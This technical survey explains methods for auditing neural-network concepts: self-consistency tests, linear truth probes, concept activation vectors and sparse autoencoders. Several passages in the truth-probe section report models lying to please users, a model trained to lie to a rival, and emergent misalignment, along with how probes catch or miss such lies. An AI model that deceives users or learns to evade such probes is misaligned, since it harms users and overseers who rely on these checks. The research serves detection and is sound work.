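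To measure random variation, they ran 200 of the tests five times each. On average, 92.3 percent of a test's runs gave its most common result. This variation is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores, but it could explain much of the disagreement over valid examples, where models contradicted themselves only about 5 or 6 percent of the time.

A model can still be wrongly counted as inconsistent because it is poor at writing questions. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, barely above chance. But if one of the original options was still correct after the rewrite, a model that chose it would be right, and the test would count it as inconsistent.

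A high consistency score isn't necessarily a good sign either. Models with higher scores reproduced more of a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had validated, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' medical knowledge. But within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about that concept. The association across models was also much weaker when the researchers excluded a test in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete rationale and then judges it. One possible explanation is that a model that readily approves incomplete reasoning will seem consistent and also overlook omissions in medical advice.

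Studies from late 2026 suggest that many failures to apply a concept have causes other than a missing or unstable definition. *KLEAR* (2026) tested models on Korean-language questions that required different degrees of applying knowledge. On the more demanding questions, K-EXAONE still got 24 percent wrong and A.X K1 got 35 percent wrong after receiving the knowledge they needed. Adding statements about how to apply that knowledge fixed nearly two thirds of these errors but also made some correct answers wrong. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), GPT-5.6-terra answered questions about contracts, and about half of its initial errors remained after it received the relevant definition from the contract.

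Training can also reduce the mismatch between the answers a model produces and its judgements of them. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) describes a method that brings a model's probability of producing an answer closer to its own judgement of that answer. The method improved results on several tasks, including one about which categories things belong to. An auditor should find out whether a model has had such training, because agreement between its answers and judgements may then be weaker evidence of how it would use the concept elsewhere.

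### Asking a model and reading its activations

A model's answers can also leave out information that its activations contain. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, asked four models with about 7 billion parameters whether sentences were ambiguous. They started from 40 ambiguous sentences or pairs of similar-sounding sentences and altered them to make 1,529 items. In "The man saw the woman with the telescope", either person may have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps the ambiguity, but "book" removes it because the man could not use a book to see her.

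Weighted by the number of items of each type, the models' accuracy works out at between 41 and 49 percent, which is worse than the 56 percent they would have scored by always answering "no". Gemma was the most accurate on sentences with ambiguous grammar, but only because it answered "yes" to almost all of them.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3 and Gemma. At the last noun and the final punctuation mark, the probes reached 90 percent accuracy or more from the fifth layer on. At the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer, they reached 85 to 90 percent from the twelfth layer on. The information was apparently available there, but the models failed to use it.

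This comparison is less impressive than it looks. The probes used only 142 variations of the telescope sentence, while the prompts covered the whole dataset. The probes also learned from labelled examples, which the models didn't get. In these variations, a probe could do well by learning whether the last noun names something to see with, which is easier than detecting ambiguity. The probes failed on activations from the first layer, so they probably didn't just memorise particular nouns, but later layers could easily encode that binoculars and telescopes are optical instruments. A fairer test would train the probe on some ambiguous sentences and try it on completely different ones.

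The gap between asking a model and measuring it directly may also be smaller in larger models. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared direct measurements of models' linguistic ability with the models' answers to questions about language. For the languages with the most training data, the gap in accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.038 as models grew. For languages with little or no training data, the gap stayed small, mainly because the direct measurements were close to chance.

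### What answers can establish

If a model writes a slant rhyme and then judges that it isn't one, it has used the concept inconsistently on that occasion. This matters to anyone who plans to let a model check its own work. But an auditor can't tell from the answers which internal representation was responsible. The model may have two unconnected representations of slant rhyme, one for writing and one for judging, or it may have a single good representation but a poor grasp of how words sound. Repeating the query, reversing the question and asking people to label the examples can rule out some explanations, but several internal causes could still produce the same answers.

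The incoherence test is also much better at finding fragmentation than conflation. A model that conflates weight with mass might write that a cart is easier to accelerate on the Moon because it weighs less, and later judge the statement correct for the same reason, so its incoherence score would be 0. Peter would also pass, because he would give the lake in front of him as an example of water and then agree that it was one. Both uses of the concept contain the same mistake, so an outside examiner has the same difficulty that philosophers found with reflection.

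To catch conflation by asking, an auditor needs a question whose answer depends on which of the two meanings is used, such as whether the cart is easier to accelerate on the Moon. The auditor must already know the distinction to write such a question.

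## Checking with probes: the case of truth

An auditor who can read a model's activations can train a probe to recognise a concept in one kind of sentence and then test it on another kind, instead of relying on the model's answers. If the probe still works, the model probably represents something that both kinds have in common, which is Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement. If it fails, either the model or the probe may be at fault. Researchers have tested truth this way more than any other concept, mostly in the hope of detecting when a model states something it represents as false.

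### Fitting and testing a probe

The auditor starts with labelled statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia", and records an activation for each at one layer. Most studies use the last position in the statement, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train a probe of the form

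probability of "true" = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Here *h* is the activation, *μ* is the average activation in the training set, and *w* is a list of weights that training adjusts to fit the labels. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The weights define a direction in activation space, called the truth direction for that layer. A simpler method sets *w* to the average activation for the true statements minus the average for the false ones.

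The test then uses statements that differ from the training set in subject, grammatical form or preceding text. One measure of how well the direction carries over requires a second probe, trained on the new statements. The auditor calculates the cosine between the two directions, *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

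The other measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), uses the old probe unchanged. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

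A probe with no information about truth has an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that almost every false statement scores higher than almost every true one, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Such a probe has information about truth, but its scores are reversed, and changing their sign turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*. A pooled AUROC can also be 0.5 when a probe is always right about affirmative sentences and always backwards about negated ones, because the two can cancel out. It is therefore safer to calculate the AUROC separately for each kind of sentence.

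### Negated sentences

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on affirmative sentences and found that it could tell true sentences from false ones on new subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed when they inserted "not" into the sentences. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlated with truth only in sentences like those it was trained on, as Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recount in *Truth is Universal*. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that a probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences about one subject worked on other subjects, but it remained unclear why the probe needed both kinds.

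Bürger and colleagues explain this with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

*a* = *μ* + *τg* + *τps*

where *μ* is the average activation for the subject, *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction *g* always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction *s* points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. In Llama 3 8B, *g* separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on German sentences and on sentences joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data.

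The equation predicts when a probe will fail. In affirmative sentences, the true and false averages differ by 2(*g* + *s*), so a probe that uses the difference between averages points along *g* + *s*. In negated sentences, they differ by 2(*g* − *s*). The gap that the probe finds between true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

(*g* + *s*) · (*g* − *s*) = |*g*|² − |*s*|²

If *g* is longer than *s*, the probe classifies negated statements correctly. If *s* is longer, it labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the two are equally long, it can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones.

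All three seem to happen in the same network. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using affirmative statements about cities. The probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, while those in the middle layers classified them correctly. At layer 7, *s* accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and *g* for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 percent, and in later layers *g* accounted for more than *s*. The two-direction picture therefore appears to describe one stage of the processing.

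The product *τp* helps explain what *s* stands for. It equals 1 exactly when the sentence would be true without any "not". "The city of Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so it has the same *τp* as "The city of Paris is in France". A natural reading is that the early layers represent the association between Paris and France, and the "not" takes effect only later. An auditor who used only affirmative sentences could not distinguish *τp* from truth, because the two labels would agree on every example.

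Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls such complete agreement *perfect aliasing* and shows how badly it can mislead. In one experiment, a Gemma 2 model receives a secret bit (0 or 1) in its prompt and learns from rewards to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same. A probe trained on those conversations to find the true bit had an average AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with a rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

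### Different subjects and tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger change than negation by comparing probes across seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. The probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, which is somewhat different from whether a statement supplied by someone else is true. Probes trained on similar trivia sets worked on each other's questions, but most others transferred poorly. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5. When the researchers forced the probes to use as few activation coordinates as possible, most pairs shared less than 15 percent of them.

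"Orthogonal" overstates some of these results. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space used here usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0. The poor transfer is better evidence than the cosines.

Cosines can also be low for a reason that has nothing to do with truth. Suppose activations vary only along the first of three coordinates. Probes with the weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of just 0.1, but their scores rise and fall together perfectly, because the second and third coordinates never change. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by using Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction:

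*u*ᵀΣ*v* / (√(*u*ᵀΣ*u*) √(*v*ᵀΣ*v*))

This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. It is therefore the better measure for an auditor, though it requires a working probe in both domains.

Ying and colleagues used it to study Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the other four. The probes failed almost completely, with AUROCs of about 0.55, when the model lied to please a user by changing its answer to match the user's stated opinion. Some of this failure seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on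 these lies in the raw model, but only 0.62 in the assistant.

They also failed on a dataset in which the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers counted true statements in this dataset as lies, since the user expected false ones. A probe trained on these labels scored only 0.28 on ordinary truth. This reversed result would be expected if the probe had partly picked up literal truth, which the labels called lying, so the failure may be due more to the labels than to the model.

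Other failures depend on how hard the statement is to check. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list of two cities. Its AUROC was 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) confirmed that negation and a change of source material cause failures. A change of register, such as from formal to casual language, left the truth direction largely intact.

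### Training on many domains

The strongest evidence for a general truth direction comes from probes trained on more varied data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe was 82 percent accurate on that set but averaged only 54 percent on eight others, where guessing would give 50. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight, which covered three kinds of task absent from the training data. Average accuracy rose to about 70 percent in Llama 2 7B and 77 percent in Mistral 7B. Asking Llama 2 whether each answer was correct gave 65 percent.

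Azizian and colleagues also trained on several tasks and tested on another, but their probes did much worse than probes trained on the target task. They had only six tasks to train on, while Liu and colleagues had 41 datasets. Liu and colleagues also combined readings from several places in the network, and most of the answers they labelled came from the datasets or from another model. Any of these differences could have helped their probes transfer better. Their 70 percent accuracy is still a modest success, since adding training examples from the target datasets raised accuracy in Llama 2 to 79 percent.

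Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their domains, including lies told to please a user, and it performed well in every one. They conclude that general truth directions exist even where probes trained on one domain don't transfer. But this result doesn't show that the model has a single concept of truth. If truth about cities varied only along (1, 0) and truth about arithmetic only along (0, 1), a probe with the weights (1, 1) would work in both domains, although the model's two representations would have nothing in common. Consistent with this, Azizian and colleagues found that training one probe on all seven tasks worked about as well as adding up the weights of seven separate probes. To find evidence of a shared representation, an auditor has to test the probe on a domain left out of its training.

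Ying and colleagues looked for both general and domain-specific truth directions. They repeatedly found a direction that worked in all domains, removed it from the activations and trained again. After removing several of these, and others that worked only in some domains, they still found directions that worked well in one domain and close to chance elsewhere. They therefore propose that a model has truth directions at every level of generality.

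*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found a similar mixture in small language models. Different categories of fact had their own truth directions, but these were arranged in much the same way in all fourteen models. The differences between categories are therefore unlikely to be only noise from fitting the probes.

### Preceding text and role-play

A probe's score for a statement may change with the sentence before it, even though the statement's truth normally doesn't. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put relevant premises such as "Four children are playing in some water" before statements such as "The children are wet". They also tried unrelated premises and strings of random characters. They measured error as the size of the change these caused in the probe's probability of "true", divided by the size of the change the relevant premise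 caused. If the relevant premise raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and random characters lower it to 0.4, the error is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. In Llama 2 7B, probes trained without premises often had errors close to 1, so irrelevant text changed their output about as much as relevant premises did. Training with relevant premises reduced the errors to between 0.41 and 0.79.

A truth direction could also track two different things in a text: what is true according to what the model has learned, and what is true if the text is right. These differ when the text denies something the model has learned. Schouten and colleagues found signs that a model trained to follow instructions relied more on what the text asserted than the same model without such training. The distinction matters for inference because a reasoner who supposes something for the sake of argument has to keep the supposition separate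 from what they know.

The same study gives some of the best evidence that models use truth directions when they draw conclusions. When the researchers moved a premise's activation towards "false", the probability that a statement following from it was true fell by up to about ten percentage points. However, they measured this probability with the same direction they had used to move the premise, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's answers would have changed.

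Adding even a simple question to the prompt can change what a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, and for simple facts the resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Yet such questions also made probes trained on arithmetic work better on facts about cities. An auditor who tried only one prompt could reach quite different conclusions about whether the two subjects share a concept of truth, depending on which prompt it was.

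A truth direction might also track what the current speaker would say. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, such as Darwin. They tested false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. Training the model to play the character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Prompting also had little effect, although the model played its part convincingly. When the claims were written into the trained model's own replies and a user then challenged them, the model defended them only 14 percent of the time.

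This is fairly good evidence that the direction doesn't represent what the character would say, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. After the training, the characters' false claims still scored 0.43 on average, so they must have scored well above the typical false statement to begin with. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly track how plausible or likely a statement is.

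Other training had a larger effect. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly in general. In one such model, the probe's score for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them rose by 0.28. The truth direction also rotated, with a cosine of about 0.58 between the probes for the normal and misaligned models.

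When a direction changes, the auditor can keep the old probe or train a new one. Jayabahu shows how much this choice can matter, using 14 prompts for a single unchanged model. In conversations with a rival, new probes trained for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect with an ally, but with a rival the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. It therefore makes sense to report results from both. Sturgeon and colleagues did this for emergent misalignment and found that the old probe showed a rise at least as large as the new probe's.

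### Why a probe fails to transfer

Suppose a probe trained on statements about cities fails on statements about arithmetic. The model may have several truth-like concepts, the probe may have learned something that correlates with truth only in the training statements, or the probe may have had too little data to find the right direction.

Before choosing between these, the auditor should check that a probe trained on arithmetic works on arithmetic. If it doesn't, the model may not know the answers, or may not represent their truth in a way a linear probe can read. The model's knowledge also matters when probing for the truth of facts. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found that a single direction fell further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts the model couldn't produce increased.

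The auditor can then train two further probes, keeping arithmetic out of the training data for both. One gets more statements of the same kind as before. The other gets equally many new statements, chosen so that truth and the suspected correlate no longer agree, for example by including negations. The three explanations predict different results on arithmetic:

| Explanation | More of the same statements | Statements that break the correlation |
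|---|---|---|
| Too little data | better | better |
| A correlate | little change | better |
| Several concepts | little change | little change |

The number of new statements has to be the same in both cases. Jayabahu's successful probe had about twice as many examples as the one that failed, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from breaking the correlation.

Having too few examples is probably the least common of the three causes. Liu and colleagues found that ten examples from each dataset worked almost as well as 800, while adding more kinds of task improved transfer. Variety helps partly because a feature that happens to correlate with truth in one dataset is unlikely to do so in forty.

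The main weakness of the test is that the auditor has to think of the correlate. If nobody does, the result will look like evidence of several concepts. A classifier given only the words of the statements can at least expose correlates in the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applied this check to Marks and Tegmark's results. After training on affirmative and negated sentences about cities, the wording classifier labeled 50 percent of negated sentences about Spanish words correctly, no better than chance. The probes in two Llama 2 models labeled 96 and 99 percent correctly, so wording can't explain their success.

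In another case, the wording classifier trained on "larger than" sentences got every "smaller than" sentence wrong, presumably because true "smaller than" sentences put the smaller number first. The smaller model's probe was right only 7 percent of the time, which suggests that it relied on much the same cue. The larger model's probe was right 55 percent of the time.

If the model still seems likely to have several concepts of truth, the auditor can test this by intervening on its activations. Moving them along the truth direction for cities should also change the model's judgements about arithmetic if it has a single concept, but only its judgements about cities if the concepts are separate. Ying and colleagues ran part of this experiment by steering a smaller Llama model as it answered factual questions. Most directions specific to one domain slightly increased its preference for correct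 answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, which a probe can read but the model doesn't use. This remains a guess, because the effects were small and the researchers used the general direction from only one procedure.

The most direct test for equivocation would use statements that combine the two domains, such as "Paris is in France and 37 + 15 = 52". The auditor would change the truth reading of one half and check whether the model's judgement of the whole statement changes as it should.

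Of the failures so far, the one on negated sentences in early layers is the clearest case of a probe detecting a correlate of truth. The poor transfer between question-answering tasks could still have more than one explanation.

### Concept activation vectors

The same problems affect concepts other than truth. A concept activation vector is a direction in a model's activations, usually an image classifier's, that separates examples of a concept from other examples. To test whether a concept such as "striped" matters for a class such as "tiger", researchers move each tiger image's activation slightly along the vector and see whether the classifier's score for "tiger" rises. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of images for which it rises.

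Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, first ask whether vectors from different layers mean the same thing. Let *f* be the processing between two layers, *a*₁ and *a*₂ an image's activations in them, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ the vectors for the concept. The vectors are consistent if

*f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *a*₂ + *v*₂

for every image, and the distance between the two sides measures the error. For stripes in a standard image classifier, the error was smaller than for random directions but never zero, even when the researchers searched for the best possible *v*₂. This alone is no cause for alarm, since a network can transform a concept from layer to layer and still use it consistently. Contradictory TCAV scores are more worrying. In a network trained on simple shapes, the concept "cross" counted in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next.

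The researchers measure this disagreement by finding the share *k* of layers in which the TCAV score is above the average for random vectors, then calculating |2(*k* − 0.5)|, which is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for the simple shapes and 0.87 for photographs, but 23 percent of the values for shapes and 14 percent of those for photographs were 0.5 or lower. An auditor who examines only one layer could easily get one of these cases wrong.

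Vectors can also be entangled, so that a vector for one concept responds to another. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of an image dataset. In the first, red shapes were as likely to be triangles as any other shape. In the second, all red shapes were triangles, but triangles could have other colours. In the third, red shapes were the only triangles. The cosine between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" rose with each version, and in the third it was almost as high as the cosine between two vectors for the same concept. In the second version, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". Yet the network recognised every striped triangle in the test images, so it probably didn't rely on redness.

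Computing the cosine between every pair of concept vectors is a quick way to find entanglement, but it doesn't show whether the network itself mixes the concepts or only the vectors do. Images that show one concept without the other, such as red squares, can help distinguish these cases. If the vector for "triangle" gives red squares higher scores than blue ones, it is at least partly a vector for "red". The auditor can then check whether the network also mistakes red squares for triangles.

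A vector's meaning also depends on the examples used to create it. When all the striped objects in the training examples were on the left of the image, the vector represented stripes on the left. To detect this in image classifiers that keep track of position, Nicolson and colleagues recommend mapping how strongly the vector weights each part of the image.

The choice of negative examples can matter just as much. In a network for diagnosing melanoma, vectors for clinical features separated positive examples from random images with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy, so the researchers also used images without the feature as negatives. But a vector that separates regular streaks from no streaks may mainly represent streaks of any kind. One can check this by comparing it with the vector for irregular streaks, which should point in a clearly different direction.

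In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) makes the choice of negatives explicit by always defining a vector between two named concepts, such as the handwritten digits 6 and 0. Walker builds each vector from pairs of examples near the boundary between the two concepts. Naming both concepts allows a further check, because the vector from 6 to 7 plus the vector from 7 to 0 should point roughly the same way as the vector from 6 to 0. In a small digit classifier, Walker's vectors passed this kind of test more often than ordinary concept activation vectors.

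## Checking with sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, an auditor must first choose a concept and collect labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels because it learns its dictionary of directions from the network's activations alone. It might therefore reveal a confusion nobody had thought to test for. If each direction matched one of the network's concepts, an auditor could search the dictionary for any that stood for two things. But a dictionary can be ambiguous when the network's concepts are not, and the network can misuse a concept that looks clear in the dictionary.

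### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE has two parts. The encoder works out how strongly each feature in the dictionary is present in an activation *x*, and the decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild the activation:

*f* = σ(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

The list *f* has one strength for each feature, and each column of *D* is a feature's direction. *E* is a table of weights, *c* sets how much evidence each feature needs before it activates, and *b* is a fixed offset that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The function σ is often a ReLU, so no strength is negative. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

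|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the strengths of the active features, and λ sets its weight. The directions have a fixed length, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer. Two newer designs change σ. TopK keeps only the *k* strongest features and needs no penalty, while JumpReLU sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold.

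Researchers expected sparsity to give each feature one meaning. The rotated directions from earlier, (0.71, 0.71) for "French" and (−0.71, 0.71) for "dog", show why. A dictionary with these two directions describes a French text without dogs using one feature of strength 1. A dictionary made of the neurons' own directions and their opposites needs two features of strength 0.71, so its penalty is 1.41 instead of 1, before multiplying by λ. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty.

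For a French text that does mention a dog, the second dictionary has the lower penalty. The text's activation is (0, 1.41), which takes two features of strength 1 from the first dictionary but only one, of strength 1.41, from the second. The first dictionary has the lower penalty overall if texts with both properties are less than about 0.7 times as common as texts with exactly one. This condition fails for concepts that usually occur together, even if each concept is rare.

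### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Larger dictionaries often divide up a concept that a smaller one covers with a single feature, so "mathematics" might become "algebra" and "geometry". Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B had one feature for words starting with a small "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". An auditor can usually find the pieces and treat them as one concept. The researchers found split features by adding features to a small probe one at a time and checking whether its F1 score jumped.

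Absorption is harder to notice. In another dictionary for the same model, one feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't activate on the word "short". A feature for "short" activated instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the usual feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the "short" feature's direction, removing the feature made little difference.

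The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1). The activation for the word "short" is then (1, 1). Two separate features would have a penalty of 2. A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of 1.41, if the "starts with S" feature stays off. Absorption therefore fragments the general concept, and an auditor has to combine the S feature with an unknown number of features for particular words to recover it. It also causes some conflation, because the "short" feature represents both the word and its first letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

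Small dictionaries have a different problem, called hedging. If an SAE has too few features to represent two related concepts separately, it tends to mix part of one into the feature for the other. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) traced this to the reconstruction error. Suppose a dictionary has just one feature. A general concept with the direction (1, 0) is present alone in 30 percent of inputs, and a more specific concept with the direction (0, 1) joins it in another 10 percent. If the feature points exactly along the general concept, the average squared error is 0.10, all of it from the missing specific concept. Turning the feature about 17 degrees towards the specific concept lowers the error to 0.07, so training favours a feature that mixes the two.

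To look for hedging in a real model, the researchers added one feature to a dictionary of 8,192, then continued training both the enlarged dictionary and a copy without the addition. The new feature responded to web page code that loads CSS style sheets. The existing feature that lost the largest share of the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. Before the addition, the "rel" feature had apparently also contained part of the style sheet concept.

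Hedging decreased as dictionaries grew, but every SAE tested, including those with 65,536 features, still showed some. Larger dictionaries therefore have less hedging but more absorption. Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption by requiring small subsets of the dictionary to rebuild the activation on their own, but each subset is in effect a small dictionary, so hedging increases. Giving the smaller subsets less weight in training improved most of the scores the researchers measured but eliminated neither problem.

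### The dictionary's concepts and the network's concepts

An ambiguous feature doesn't necessarily mean that the network has confused two concepts. Both studies by Chanin and coauthors include toy experiments in which the researchers made up activations from perfectly distinct concepts, and the SAEs still learned features that mixed them. In the case of "short", the fault was also in the SAE's dictionary, since the model could spell the word and a linear probe on its activations detected the initial S.

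Conversely, a tidy feature can accurately reflect a concept that the network misuses, as the single neuron for heaviness does in the Moon example. An auditor who looked only for untidy features would miss the problem.

Whether a feature looks untidy also depends on the auditor's vocabulary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs. A feature that activates for tigers and cars mixes two human concepts, but its inputs still form a single set, which might be a coherent category for the network. The auditor's starting point matters too. Someone searching for features that activate for every tiger would find this one and might take it for a tiger feature, while someone who started from the feature would see that it also activates for cars.

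Combining features can often make them more selective, for example by counting a concept as present only when several features are active together. But Zhang and colleagues prove that in a ReLU SAE, any such combination that covers two activations also covers every activation on the line between them. If activations for mild weather lay between those for freezing and scorching weather, no such combination could cover both extremes without also covering mild weather, however large the dictionary.

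An auditor can check whether an ambiguity lies in the feature or in the network itself by training a linear probe to separate the two meanings using the full activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the network has kept the information that the feature lost. A linear probe can fail even when the information is present, and its success doesn't show that the network uses the information.

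### PS-Eval and words with two meanings

SAE developers usually report reconstruction error and sparsity, neither of which directly measures meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces PS-Eval, a test built from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" means the same thing in sentences about a clearing in the jungle and a gap between someone's teeth, but something else in a sentence about astronauts.

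For each sentence, the test finds the feature that is most active on the shared word. There are four possible results for a pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same feature | correct | conflation |
| Different features | fragmentation | correct |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that get the same feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that get different features. Precision is the share of same-feature pairs that have the same meaning. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

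No single score is enough. A dictionary that picked one of 24,576 features at random for each sentence would almost never pick the same one twice, so it would have nearly perfect specificity. A dictionary that always gave the same feature would have perfect recall and a respectable F1 score. Here are these two extremes next to three publicly available SAEs:

| Dictionary | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
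|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Always the same feature | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The SAEs for Pythia and Gemma were barely more accurate than chance and had lower F1 scores than a dictionary with one feature for everything.

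The main experiments used new SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, mostly on its fourth layer. ReLU SAEs had the highest F1 score at 0.76, followed by JumpReLU at 0.66 to 0.67 and TopK at 0.62 to 0.65, depending on the settings. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that designs with a better balance of reconstruction and sparsity don't necessarily separate meanings better.

ReLU also led in the sixth layer, but the order of TopK and JumpReLU is doubtful. One JumpReLU dictionary had a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.50, which is almost what a dictionary would score if it used a single feature for everything. One of the TopK dictionaries had the highest precision in the fourth layer, and in the sixth layer the best TopK score was slightly above the best JumpReLU score. The ReLU dictionary had about 531 features active at once to describe an activation of only 768 numbers, so the ranking may not apply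 to sparser SAEs with a few dozen active features.

Accuracy generally rose with dictionary size. In the fourth layer, it rose from 0.60 with 8 times as many features as dimensions to 0.67 with 64 times as many, then fell slightly at 128 times. In the sixth layer, it was still rising at 128 times.

Specificity increased from about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onwards. Within a layer, it was higher in the output of the attention mechanism, which moves information between words, than in other parts. The researchers infer that deeper layers and attention help to separate meanings. They may be right, but specificity alone is weak evidence, since random features would score even higher. The attention output had a lower F1 score than the other parts, and reconstruction got worse in the deeper layers, so the features in both places may instead have been less consistent.

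Another weakness is that the most active feature may be unrelated to the word's meaning. The researchers looked at which words certain features promote in the output. For "space", one feature promoted "flight" and "gravity" and the other promoted "Layout" and "vacated", so the dictionary had separated the senses. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the feature's most strongly promoted output was "oons", the end of "balloons". The test would still count this pair as correct because a different feature was most active in the other sentence.

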